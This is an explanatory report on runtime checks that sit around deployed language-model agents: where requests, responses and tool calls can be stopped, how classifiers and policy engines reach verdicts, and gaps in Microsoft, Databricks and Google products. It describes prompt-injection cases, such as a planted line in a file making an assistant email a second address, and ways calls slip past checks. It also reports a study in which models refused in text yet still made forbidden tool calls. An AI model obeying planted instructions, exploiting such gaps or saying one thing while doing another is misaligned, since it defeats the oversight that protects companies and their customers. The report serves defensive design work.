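# Runtime checks on model access, response release and tool actions in deployed LLM systems

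## Where a request, a response or a tool call can be stopped

A runtime check examines one item in a deployed language model system, such as a user's request or an answer the model has just written, and decides whether it may proceed. The check runs in software outside the model, separate from the training that teaches the model to refuse, and applies to whatever the model outputs. A company may have several such checks, such as a filter on incoming messages, a permission on the customer database, and a confirmation box before a payment. Microsoft reports that its customers had been assembling these checks team by team. Some newer designs send them all through one decision path, where classifiers supply evidence and written rules determine the outcome. Builders of such a path must choose where to place the checks and how much delay and mistaken blocking of legitimate work to accept.

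A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a program and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software around the model, called the host, reads the request and runs the program. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the word "agent" for an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Nothing the model writes has any effect until the host acts on it, so the host can wait for a check before acting.

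### One request from start to finish

An employee asks an assistant to summarise a customer's file and email the summary to a supplier. The host passes the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call for the file. The host fetches the file, adds its text to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then writes the summary in a second tool call, to a mail program, with the supplier's address in a separate field. The host sends the email and reports the result to the model, which writes a closing message telling the employee that the summary is on its way.

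The host can hold something at five places along this route. Each is a checkpoint, which some specifications call an "intervention point".

| Checkpoint | What waits there | A possible reason to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | The request and, on later calls, the file's text as well | This employee may not use this model for customer data |
| After the model's reply | Everything the model wrote, including any tool call | The draft summary contains the customer's home address |
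| Before the tool runs | The name of the tool and its inputs | The recipient is outside the company |
| After the tool returns | The text of the file, on its way to the model | Someone has planted an instruction to the assistant in the file |
| Before the final answer | The message to the employee | The message repeats an account number that the employee may not see |

The first of these checkpoints controls model access, meaning whether this user or agent may send this request to this model. The last controls response release. A tool call passes two checkpoints in quick succession, first as part of the model's reply and again when the host has worked out which program to run with which inputs. In the example, the host calls the model three times and runs two tools, so it passes a checkpoint eleven times before the employee reads anything. Running a half-second check each time, one after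 another, would add more than five seconds.

Few systems run every check at every point. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, offers four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The Agent Control Specification, a Microsoft design for a common decision path, has eight. Available checkpoints may also go unused. In Foundry, an agent's settings replace those of its underlying model, so if the agent's settings cover only input and output, its tool calls go unscanned even when the model's settings are strict.

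### From a score to a verdict

Suppose the host is holding the email, and the company has a rule that no personal data may go to a recipient who is not on an approved list. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses almost the same rule. The host can check the recipient by looking up the address on the list. Whether a summary contains personal data depends on its meaning, so the host needs a classifier, a model that scores or labels content or an action, to check it. The classifier reads the summary and returns, say, 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company sets a threshold that turns the score into a flag, so the classifier flags this email if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8.

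Either setting will produce mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that a check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous items that it lets through. Take some invented figures: of 1,000 outgoing emails, 950 comply with the rule and 50 break it. At a threshold of 0.5 the check blocks 19 of the 950 and misses 5 of the 50, a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10%. (Recall, the share of dangerous items that it catches, is then 90%.) At 0.8 it might block only 4 legitimate emails but miss 15 dangerous ones. Ray writes the same two quantities as conditional probabilities, with *s* for the score and θ for the threshold:

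- false positive rate = P(*s* ≥ θ, given that the item complies)
- false negative rate = P(*s* < θ, given that the item breaks the rule)

Thresholds can be misread, and their effect can change. Foundry uses named levels instead of numbers. Its "low" setting flags content of low severity and above, so the lowest setting flags the most. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores from 0 to 1, and OpenAI warns that rules based on those scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

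A flag is only evidence. The policy engine applies the rules to that evidence, and the enforcement point carries out the result. Both terms come from computer security. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a policy engine as the component that decides whether to grant, deny or revoke a subject's access to a resource, and a policy enforcement point as the component that enforces those decisions. It also includes a "policy information point", which supplies facts needed for the decision. A content classifier fits this role well, although NIST was writing about access to networks and data.

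In the example, the policy engine receives the classifier's score, the recipient's address and the approved list, and returns a verdict. It may allow the email, allow it with a warning to the employee, deny it, escalate it to a manager, or transform it, for instance by redacting the customer's phone number. The mail program runs only if the enforcement point lets the call through.

Because the engine weighs several facts, the whole check can have different error rates from the classifier. Suppose the supplier is on the approved list and needs the customer's address to make a delivery. The classifier correctly reports personal data, but a host that blocked on that flag alone would stop a legitimate email. OpenAI describes a similar case in chat, where a model's refusal can be flagged because it discusses the harmful subject it is refusing to help with. It advises developers to treat scores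 as signals, not automatic blocks. Its service can also return an error instead of a score, so the rules have to cover missing scores.

### Permission and content

Access control determines whether a caller may take an action, based on identities and permissions. In the example, the employee has the right to open customer files, and the assistant's mail account has the right to send. A content check examines what an item contains. The email could pass access control at every step and still disclose a customer's bank details to the wrong company. Conversely, a summary with nothing sensitive in it would pass any content check, even if the employee should not have opened that customer's file.

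Some decisions fall between these two kinds of check. In an example from Microsoft, an agent can safely use a credential for Slack, the workplace messaging service, to post a meeting summary until it has read a document marked confidential or someone has added outsiders to the group. The credential is still the same and the text of the post may look harmless, but the history of the session has changed, and conventional access control cannot express that. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call the missing part "action control". In their usage, access control covers the data an agent may reach, while action control covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do, with these decisions made at the moment of action. They present the term as their own working vocabulary, not an established one, but the distinction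 is useful because permission to read a customer file does not imply permission to mail a summary of it.

### How the checks began, and what text filters miss

The first widely available checks were text filters around chat. In August 2022 OpenAI released the Moderation endpoint, a free service that checks text sent by developers. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described classifiers for sexual, hateful and violent content and for content that promotes self-harm. A detector like this, supplied by the provider for common risks, is called a built-in detector. OpenAI later extended the service to images and calibrated the scores to reflect how likely the content is to belong to a category (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*).

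Open guard models followed in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that existing moderation tools did not distinguish risks posed by the user from those posed by the assistant. Each tool also enforced a fixed policy and was available only through the provider's interface, so developers could not retrain it. Meta's researchers therefore labelled about 14,000 prompts and responses, trained a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on three quarters of them, kept the rest for evaluation, and published the model's weights. The model takes a written policy as part of its input and judges prompts and responses under separate instructions. In the researchers' example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. A company can adapt the classifier by replacing the policy's categories with its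 own or by training the model further.

All of these tools judged what people and models said to each other. Tool calls are harder to judge because the right verdict depends on facts outside the text. Suppose the email in the example reads, "The customer has moved and wants deliveries at her home address from March." A text filter can score that sentence, but the sentence is routine if the tool saves it as a note in the company's own records and may break the rule if the tool emails it to an outsider. Microsoft raises this problem with classifiers in general, saying that they often receive isolated text without the name of the tool about to run, the labels on the data or the context that the agent has accumulated. OpenAI's current moderation service covers the inputs to a tool call and the tool's output, but still leaves out the tool's name, description and schema (the formal list of inputs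 that the tool accepts).

What the agent has read beforehand can matter even more. Someone might plant a line in the customer file telling the assistant to send a copy of the summary to a second address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model was only supposed to read. The resulting tool call is an email with ordinary text, and it looks wrong only when compared with the employee's request, which never mentioned a second recipient. The guard model in *ToolSafe* (2026) therefore takes the proposed action, the interaction history and the user's request as inputs. In a single pass, it judges whether the request is harmful and whether the action is linked to a third party's attack, and then whether the call is safe.

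Reading the history also exposes a guard to the attacker's text, which can manipulate the guard if it is built on a language model. As a precaution, the request classifier in *POLAR* (2026) has standing instructions to treat the user's text as untrusted and to classify it without ever obeying it, but this doesn't guarantee that the classifier will resist manipulation.

A check on a model's text can also miss a forbidden tool call when the model refuses in text but makes the call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields and tried to provoke forbidden calls. In a pharmaceutical scenario, one model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but still called the tools that query clinical data and export a document. Even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the models to verify authorisation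 before any call, 219 runs combined a refusal in text with a forbidden call. The study tested the models' own refusals, not filters. But it scored the last message of each run, after the tool calls had finished, and a text filter at that point would have found a refusal and released it.

### What a late stop can still undo

The consequences of a mistake differ across the items in the example. If the host stops the request before the model call, the employee can rephrase it, and the company has not paid for an answer. If the host stops the final message, it can discard the draft and ask the model for another, although part of the draft may already be on the screen if the employee sees the answer appear word by word. Reading the customer file does not change the company's records, and the host can still keep the file's text from the model. But once the mail server has accepted the email, the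 checkpoint after the tool receives only a receipt and can no longer stop the email.

So the check that matters for the email is the one before the tool runs. Wrongly sending an email is worse than wrongly blocking one, because a sent email can't be taken back, while a block takes the employee some minutes and perhaps a call to a colleague to resolve. That is a reason to set a lower threshold for blocking outgoing mail than for blocking the closing message, or to bring in a person. OpenAI recommends human approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. Microsoft asks developers during set-up whether an agent can take consequential actions, with sending emails as its first example, and adds controls on actions if they answer yes.

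The host first has to know which calls have such effects. *POLAR* sorts each request by whether it needs only a text answer, read-only tools, or tools that change something, including writes, cancellations, payments and sends. Labels on tools can help. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind an open standard for connecting models to tools, explains that developers can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or open to the outside world. By default, the standard treats an unlabeled tool as not read-only, potentially destructive, and open to the outside world. But all labels are only hints, so a policy engine that skipped its checks for any tool marked "read-only" would be trusting whoever labeled it.

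Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public interface and found that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Because these calls are so rare, a slow and strict check on them alone would add little to the average delay. The figure should be treated with some caution because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls, often without seeing the customer's wider system. Software engineering also made up nearly half of the sample, so the figure heavily reflects long runs of file edits. An assistant that handles correspondence would have a far higher share of irreversible calls, and in the employee's request the share is one tool call in two.

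## What the published specifications define

Several companies have published documents for systems that send requests, responses and tool calls through one decision path. An unusually detailed set covers the Agent Control Specification (ACS), the design with eight checkpoints, which Microsoft announced on June 2, 2026. ACS is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source collection of security software for agents. Such documents describe what should happen at each step, and readers can use them to test whether the steps fit together. They can't show how often a dangerous email gets through or a legitimate one is held up, because that depends on a particular company's classifiers, rules and traffic.

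Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the overview in the toolkit's documentation, describes ACS as a public preview whose interfaces and file format may change before general release. The June announcement had four verdicts (allow, warn, deny and escalate) and treated redaction as a separate "effect". The toolkit's version has since dropped effects and made transform a fifth verdict, according to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the readme file that accompanies the code.

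### Eight checkpoints in one file

A company that adopts ACS writes a manifest, a configuration file that lists the checkpoints in use, the policy for each, and the tools and classifiers that the policies refer to. At each listed checkpoint, the host sends ACS a description of the situation and waits for a verdict. ACS supplies the policy engine but cannot itself stop an action such as sending an email, so the host remains the enforcement point.

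With the rules in a manifest, a security team can review one file instead of searching prompts and application code. Microsoft points out that agent frameworks already have hooks for checks, but a company using several frameworks has to rewrite the same rule for each. With ACS, a Python program and a Node program can load the same manifest and get the same verdict, because both call the same underlying code.

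The email example passes the eight checkpoints as follows.

| Checkpoint in ACS | When the host asks for a verdict | Times in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session begins | 1 |
| `input` | When the employee's request arrives | 1 |
| `pre_model_call` | Before each call to the model | 3 |
| `post_model_call` | After each reply, before the host acts on it | 3 |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before the file tool or the mail tool runs | 2 |
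| `post_tool_call` | After each tool returns, before the model sees the result | 2 |
| `output` | Before the closing message reaches the employee | 1 |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | 1 |

One request thus leads to fourteen decisions if the company uses every checkpoint, but it can use fewer. The manifest in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, a worked exercise built around a mail tool, covers only `pre_tool_call` and `post_tool_call`.

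The `input` and `pre_model_call` checkpoints are easy to confuse. The `input` checkpoint runs once, before the agent starts work, and covers the employee's request. The `pre_model_call` checkpoint covers everything the host is about to send to the model, which includes the customer's file from the second call onwards. If someone has planted an instruction in that file, a check at `input` will not cover it.

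### What the policy receives

Suppose the host is about to run the mail tool. ACS puts together a policy input with five parts, shown here in simplified form and with invented values:

```
intervention_point:  pre_tool_call
policy_target:       to: orders@supplier.example
                     body: "The customer has moved and ..."
snapshot:            employee's role, approved recipients,
                     files read so far, approvals given
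annotations:         personal_data: 0.72
tool:                name: send_email, clearance: internal
```

The policy target is the item under evaluation, here the recipient and text of the email. The snapshot is the host's account of everything else that might matter. The tool entry comes from the manifest, so the company decides how to describe the mail tool. This is safer than relying on Model Context Protocol labels, which the tool's developer writes and which count only as hints.

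Annotations hold the evidence that rules can refer to. An annotator can be a classifier, a language model instructed to judge the item, or an outside service such as a scanner for leaked data. The manifest names the annotators, and each checkpoint switches on the ones it needs and specifies which part of the input to send them. ACS then has the host's code run the annotator and stores the result under the annotator's name. The annotator only produces this result. It cannot block or edit the email, and even a score of 0.99 has no effect unless a rule refers to it. A company can therefore replace a built-in detector with its own classifier without changing the rest of the path, though it will have to revisit the threshold if a score of 0.7 from the new classifier means something different from a 0.7 from the old one.

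This arrangement adds delay. The manifest fields that Microsoft lists turn annotators on by checkpoint, not by tool, so a slow language-model judge at `pre_tool_call` would examine the harmless request to read the customer's file as well as the email, unless the host's own code skips that check. The annotators also finish before the policy starts, so a rule cannot use a fast classifier's score to decide whether to run a slower check. A company that wants such a cascade (a fast check on everything, then a slower one on whatever the first flags) has to build it inside the annotator.

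### From evidence to verdict

A policy then turns the five parts into a verdict. Companies can write it in Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, or in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon. Both work on structured fields such as a recipient's address or a numerical score, and neither involves a language model. In April 2026, before it announced ACS, Microsoft reported from its own measurements that policy evaluation in the toolkit added less than a millisecond per call for typical sets of rules. That figure excludes the annotators, which account for nearly all the delay when one of them is a language model.

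Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, with the qualification that the same manifest and snapshot produce the same verdict only if the annotators also return the same results. For example, a language-model judge might score an email at 0.72 today and 0.45 tomorrow. With a threshold of 0.5, ACS would block the email today and send it tomorrow, but it would still be deterministic in this sense because the judge's score changed.

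The host must carry out the verdict it receives. If the verdict is transform, ACS also supplies an altered version of the item, which the host must use in place of the original.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification Python SDK*, the guide to the Python version, explains how escalate involves a person or an approval service. The host supplies a function called an approval resolver, which can approve the action, refuse it or suspend it until someone answers. If the host has no resolver, or the resolver crashes, ACS blocks the action. The resolver never receives a deny, so a manager can't overrule one through this route. A company that wants managers to make the final decision on outgoing mail must write its rule to return escalate.

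Approval also releases the original item unaltered, so a rule cannot use one verdict both to redact the phone number and to ask a manager. If the host suspends at `post_tool_call`, the email has already been sent. When approval arrives, the host must deliver the stored result and not run the tool again, because that would send the supplier the same email twice.

### One score, three verdicts

The pseudocode below keeps the evidence the same to show how it is separate from the decision. A classifier for personal data returns 0.72 at three checkpoints, one each for the customer's file, the email and the closing message to the employee.

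```
score = annotations.personal_data        # 0.72 each time

if checkpoint is post_tool_call and tool is read_file:
    if score >= 0.5:
        return warn

if checkpoint is pre_tool_call and tool is send_email:
    if score >= 0.5 and recipient not in snapshot.approved:
        return deny

if checkpoint is output:
    if score >= 0.5 and not snapshot.may_see_account_number:
        return transform, with the account number removed

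return allow
```

The employee is allowed to open the file, so the model receives its text and the host logs a warning. The email goes out only if the supplier is on the approved list, although its score is the same either way. The closing message reaches the employee without the account number. A text filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged all three items and could not have distinguished them.

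The last rule needs more than a score, though. To remove the account number, the policy has to return the new text, so an annotator must supply either the number's position or a redacted copy. The tutorial's policy avoids this requirement by replacing the whole body of any email that contains a tracking token. The replacement is a fixed sentence, "Your case is ready", followed by "REDACTED" where the token was. This works for the tutorial's sample email but would erase the original text of any other email containing a token.

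The host also calls the classifier three times here because ACS keeps no state between checkpoints. The host could save the file's score and pass it in the snapshot, but the summary is a different text and may contain more or less personal data than the file.

### Errors and omissions

ACS fails closed, meaning it blocks when the check itself breaks. If the manifest is malformed, the policy crashes or a classifier fails to return a result, ACS issues a deny verdict with a reason code that begins with `runtime_error`. Policies may not use that prefix, so an operator can distinguish a failed check from a rule violation, such as one involving personal data. In Microsoft's tutorial, readers test this by pointing the manifest at a nonexistent tool name, which causes the host to receive a denial even for a harmless email.

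When a check fails closed, an outage blocks legitimate actions. If the personal-data classifier at `pre_tool_call` goes down for ten minutes, the assistant can't send email or read files during that time, because the classifier runs for every tool at that checkpoint. To the employee, these blocks are false positives, even though the classifier misclassified nothing. The ACS documents don't estimate how common such blocks are.

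Failing closed also doesn't help when a rule is missing. The tutorial's policy defaults to allow and denies email to addresses ending in `@example.net`, which stands for an outside company. Email to any other outside address goes through without an error. Email to `@EXAMPLE.NET` does too, because the policy's comparison is case-sensitive, while mail servers treat the two domains as the same. A company that wants to block unforeseen recipients has to make deny the default and list the recipients it accepts.

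Two rules in the tutorial can also conflict. One denies email to `@example.net` and the other redacts tracking tokens, so an email to `@example.net` that contains a token matches both. Rego raises an error when two rules give different values to the same verdict. ACS would correctly block the email, but the log would record a technical failure instead of an external recipient, so someone counting policy violations from the logs would miss this one.

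By default, the logs contain the verdict, the reason code and the time taken, but not the text of prompts, emails or classifier results. This protects customers' data, but a company that counts its blocked emails from the log cannot tell which were legitimate unless it keeps the emails somewhere else for review.

### Who remembers the session

ACS is stateless, meaning that no verdict depends on data kept from an earlier one. An auditor can reproduce a verdict months later from the stored snapshot, the manifest and the classifier results. But the host has to supply all relevant history for every verdict.

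For example, a rule might bar an assistant that has read a confidential file from emailing anyone outside the company. When the file tool returns, the policy can attach a "confidential" label to its verdict. The host must store that label and include it in the snapshot for the mail tool. The manifest gives the mail tool a clearance, such as "internal", and the policy compares the label with the clearance. If a programmer forgets to carry the label forward, the snapshot for the email looks like one from a session in which nobody opened a confidential file. ACS cannot detect the omission, and no error occurs that could make it fail closed.

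Tool calls can do harm in combination even when the rules permit each one. For example, an assistant could save a customer list to a shared folder and then email a link to that folder. In April, Microsoft said that the toolkit judged tool calls individually and did not yet connect permitted calls that were harmful together. An ACS rule can consider earlier calls if the host lists them in the snapshot, but someone still has to anticipate the harmful combination and write the rule.

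### Calls that never reach the path

A host can also fail to request a verdict. Microsoft supplies adapters, code that wraps popular agent frameworks so that their calls go through ACS. Frameworks often offer several ways to start the same job, and a programmer might use one that the adapter doesn't cover. The Python adapters block these uncovered methods. For example, the adapter for OpenAI's agent framework checks the ordinary `run` method and blocks the two alternatives, one of which streams the answer as the model writes it.

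Adapters do not necessarily use all eight checkpoints. Microsoft supplies two adapters for LiteLLM, a proxy server that passes requests to many companies' models. `AgentControlLiteLLMGuardrail` covers input, model, tool and output checkpoints, but `guard_litellm_proxy` requests a verdict only before and after each model call. A redaction rule placed at `output` would never run with `guard_litellm_proxy`, so Microsoft tells developers to put redaction at `post_model_call` instead. The adapter for Model Context Protocol servers covers tool calls but not the documents and prompt templates those servers can provide. It blocks known methods that it can't check.

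Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration in which a bank's support agent had to verify authorisation before it read or changed the data of sensitive customers, such as very wealthy ones. The agent had a well-tested check for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and never called it.

The company ran 72 synthetic prompts through three versions of the agent. The original violated the authorisation rule in 8% of the measured behaviour, a version with a stronger prompt in 6%, and a version with a Rego policy in none. No version mishandled legitimate requests. The Rego policy worked across services because they all reported the customer's risk tier in the same field. It treats a record without that field as "standard" and lets it through, so violations could recur if a future service omits the field. The rule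 for reading data runs at `post_tool_call`, after the lookup, so it keeps the record from the model but does not prevent the lookup.

A separate test covered people who pressed the agent to act on authority they had not proved. No single field distinguished these requests from legitimate ones, so Microsoft used a classifier and compared it with a hardened prompt on 120 new synthetic cases. Both removed all observed violations. With the hardened prompt, the agent mishandled 47% of the legitimate behaviour tested, compared with 27% with the classifier. The original agent also mishandled 27%, so the classifier did not raise the rate, but it is still a poor result for a bank's customers.

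Microsoft warns that these figures illustrate a method and don't estimate results in production. The samples are also too small to rule out violations. Even if all 120 cases had been coercive, zero violations would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5% at 95% confidence, and the limit is higher because some of the cases must have been legitimate. Still, the demonstration supports the modest claim that a written rule is a good choice where a reliable field exists, and that a classifier can do less damage than a stern prompt where there is no such field.

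### Three products and their release stages

Commercial platforms use parts of the same design. Databricks' *AI governance guide* describes Unity Gateway, which routes a company's traffic to models and tool servers. Microsoft documents the guardrails in Foundry. Google Cloud offers a "semantic governance" engine that checks tool calls against rules written in plain English.

| System | What it checks | What decides | Possible results | Release stage |
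|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Any of eight checkpoints | Rego or Cedar rules, with classifiers as evidence | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | Public preview |
| Databricks Unity Gateway | Requests to models and tool servers, and their responses | Grants, rate limits and service policies | Allow, deny, require approval | Gateway generally available, service policies in beta |
| Foundry guardrails | User input, tool call, tool response, output | Classifiers with a severity threshold | Annotate, or annotate and block | Agent guardrails in preview |
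| Google semantic governance | Tool calls that the model proposes | A language model applying written rules | Allow, deny | Not stated in Google's overview |

Permissions and rate limits are the mature part of these products. Where the companies give a release stage for checks on the content of tool calls, it is always a preview or a beta, so the details are likely to change.

### Databricks: permission first, content second

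Databricks builds its access controls on Unity Catalog, its existing system for controlling who may use which data. Administrators grant access to a model or tool server with the same kind of permission they use for a database table. Unity Gateway then authenticates each request, checks the permission, and enforces traffic and spending limits. This meets this report's definition of a model access check, since an employee without a grant for a model can't reach it.

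Service policies add a further check, which can allow a request or response, deny it or require approval, depending on who is calling and what the text contains. Databricks supplies policies for personal data, prompt injection and unsafe content, and customers can write their own. In the email example, a company could grant the assistant access to the mail server and attach a policy that requires approval when a message contains personal data. It could also remove the send tool from the server's list, and would then not need a classifier to check messages.

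The gateway also covers outside products, including the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor, if the company routes their traffic through it. It can stop only what passes through it. A coding agent often runs commands directly on a developer's laptop. The gateway can examine such a command as text in the model's reply to the agent, but not when the laptop runs it. The call to the mail server, by contrast, goes through the gateway.

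### Foundry: when the agent's settings replace the model's

A Foundry guardrail consists of controls, each of which combines a risk, one or more checkpoints and an action. Controls for risks such as violence also have a severity level. In its documentation, Microsoft calls Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", but describes Low as flagging the most content and High as flagging only the most severe. An administrator misled by these labels into choosing High for a sensitive agent would get the weakest filter short of turning it off.

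The same confusion affects Microsoft's example of how guardrails combine. A model has violence detection set to High for user input and output. An agent that uses the model has it set to Low for both and has no control for tool calls or tool responses. Foundry applies only the agent's guardrail, so it checks input and output at Low, which on the behaviour described is stricter than the model's setting. It does not scan tool calls or tool responses for violence.

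Suppose the customer's file contains a violent threat, and the employee asks this agent to forward the latest note to the supplier. The input scan passes the request because it is harmless. The file tool returns the threat, the model copies it into an email, and the mail tool sends it. Neither the file tool's response nor the email is scanned, because only two of Foundry's four checkpoints are active, the ones for user input and final output. The agent then writes "I've forwarded the note", and the output scan finds nothing wrong.

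In this example, the model's guardrail had no tool controls either, so replacing it did not create the gap. In other set-ups, replacement can create one. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's, which may include controls for tool calls even though these do nothing for the model alone. A central security team could therefore protect every agent built on a model by attaching a guardrail with all four checkpoints to that model. If a project team later gives its agent a custom guardrail for only input and output, the central controls on tool calls no longer apply to that agent. The safe practice is to copy the full set of controls into any custom guardrail.

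Agent guardrails work only for agents developed in Foundry's own agent service, not for agents from elsewhere that a company has registered in the control panel. Two risk checks in preview for models, including one for whether an answer is grounded in its sources, have no effect on agents even when an administrator adds them.

Foundry also ties decisions more closely to evidence than ACS does. A control on a model can annotate without blocking, which leaves the application to decide what to do with the flag, but a control on an agent must annotate and block. A personal-data control at the tool-call checkpoint would therefore stop the email even if the supplier is on the approved list, because the control as Microsoft describes it has no option for such a list. A company also can't run the control on its agents for a month without blocking to find out how many legitimate emails it would have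 stopped.

### Google: a language model as the judge

Google's engine examines a tool call after the model has proposed it and before the agent receives it. A gateway between the agent and the model intercepts the model's reply and sends the engine the proposed call, the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the company's rules. A language model then checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. The call must pass both checks, although a company can switch off the one on the user's intent. If the verdict is deny, the engine replaces the call with a message giving the reason, so that the agent can explain the refusal to the user.

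Administrators write the rules in ordinary English, and the engine applies them without translating them into a language such as Rego. One of Google Cloud's examples is "Disallow automated processing of refund requests, for amounts in excess of $75", which should stop an agent from refunding an $89 order. Using English is very convenient for rules that depend on meaning. Its benefit is doubtful for this one, because the refund tool receives the amount as a number and a line of Rego would compare it with 75 correctly every time. A language model will probably get it right too, but it requires a model call and might make a mistake.

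The check on intent could catch the second copy of the summary requested in a planted line in the customer's file, because the employee named only the supplier. Whether the check works depends largely on how specific the request was. In Google's example of an attack, a user tells an agent, "Read my new emails each morning and process what you can", and an incoming message contains an instruction to forward everything to an outside address. Forwarding mail is arguably a way of processing it, so the judge has to decide that the user didn't mean that, while reading a conversation that may contain the attacker's text.

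This design makes it harder to use facts from outside the conversation. The inputs Google lists include no equivalent of the ACS snapshot, where a host can put the current list of approved suppliers. A company could write the suppliers' names into the rule, but it would have to edit the rule whenever a supplier changed. It could instead have the agent look up the list first so that it appears in the conversation, though the list would only be as trustworthy as the tool that returned it.

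The engine also covers less than ACS. It has no verdict for escalation or redaction, and it doesn't check the user's request or the final answer. Google assigns checks on requests and answers to Model Armor, a separate product that scans prompts and responses, and leaves permissions to its existing access controls. The engine logs the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used in each evaluation. Every proposed tool call is delayed while a language model evaluates it, but Google's overview gives no figure for the delay.

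## What can be worked out before any test

Engineers can settle some questions about a decision path before any traffic passes through it. Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have studied when a checkpoint can guarantee that a forbidden action never happens. Engineers can also use basic probability to work out how a classifier's error rates translate into missed attacks and blocked work, and how much delay a second check adds.

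### The conditions for a guarantee

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that a user with a legitimate account could write programs to reach other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a "reference monitor", which checks a program's attempts to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor has to check every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

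An agent is in a similar position to that user. It has legitimate access to the customer files and the mail tool, and a planted instruction may be steering it. If the agent can also send mail from a command line, a check on the mail tool won't cover all the email it sends. If it can edit the folder that holds the policy, it can delete the rule.

The size condition is the hardest to meet. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but lifted that limit for most of the operating system. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because nobody could completely test 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. In ACS, the policy engine may be small, but the host assembles the snapshot, carries labels forward and enforces the verdict, so the host code that does this needs the same scrutiny. A classifier can't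 meet the condition at all. Llama Guard, for example, has 7 billion parameters, and no one can test it on every email someone might write.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out similar design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under "complete mediation", a system must check every access, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown, and designers should be wary of reusing the results of earlier checks. For example, if a manager approves emails to a supplier on Monday and the company drops that supplier on Tuesday, a host that relies on the stored approval will keep sending them.

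Another of their principles is to list what the system permits and refuse everything else, because people notice omissions from a list of permitted items sooner than omissions from a list of banned ones. An employee will soon complain if a genuine supplier is missing from the permitted recipients, but if a hostile address is missing from the banned recipients, the email goes out and probably nobody notices. Microsoft's tutorial policy has this weakness, since it bans one domain and allows all the others.

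Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of keeping shared mechanisms to a minimum counts against a single decision path, because a mechanism that serves everyone has to satisfy everyone. A mistake in a shared manifest also reaches every team that loads it. However, a company can inspect one small policy engine more thoroughly than a dozen private filters. Builders have often neglected Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) reports that simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive".

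### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some rules. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets these conditions:

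- The rule judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read one, and ACS uses its "confidential" label for this purpose.

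A rule about what someone can infer falls outside this class. Suppose the supplier must learn nothing about the customer's health. Whether an email breaks that rule depends on how it would have read if the customer's health had been different, but the monitor has only the email that was written. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as "no email after reading a medical file", but that rule also blocks harmless emails.

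A monitor that can only halt an agent also can't make it do useful work. No finite run violates the rule "every legitimate request eventually gets an answer", because the answer might still come. Adding a 30-second deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the agent doesn't produce an answer before the deadline.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that a monitor able to suppress actions and insert them later can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, which gives it more reach than a monitor that can only halt the run. For example, a rule might require every email to a supplier to have a matching entry in the customer's log. A run with only the email breaks the rule until the agent writes the entry. A halting monitor has to either stop the email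 or let it through with no guarantee that the entry will follow. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold the email until the agent proposes the entry, then release both together.

Ligatti and colleagues also define two requirements for any monitor. It is "sound" if everything it lets out obeys the rule (no false negatives), and "transparent" if it leaves the meaning of rule-abiding runs unchanged (no false positives). An agent's monitor usually can't meet both requirements. *Kairos* (2026), a design that holds an agent's effects on the outside world until it has validated them, explains that whether an action is authorised often depends on where the data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block an action must therefore err towards refusing legitimate work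 or letting attacks through.

### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (August 2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues apply these conditions to an agent's tools and prove some properties of the resulting design, which they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). They work at Redpanda, a data company that uses a fuller version in its own product.

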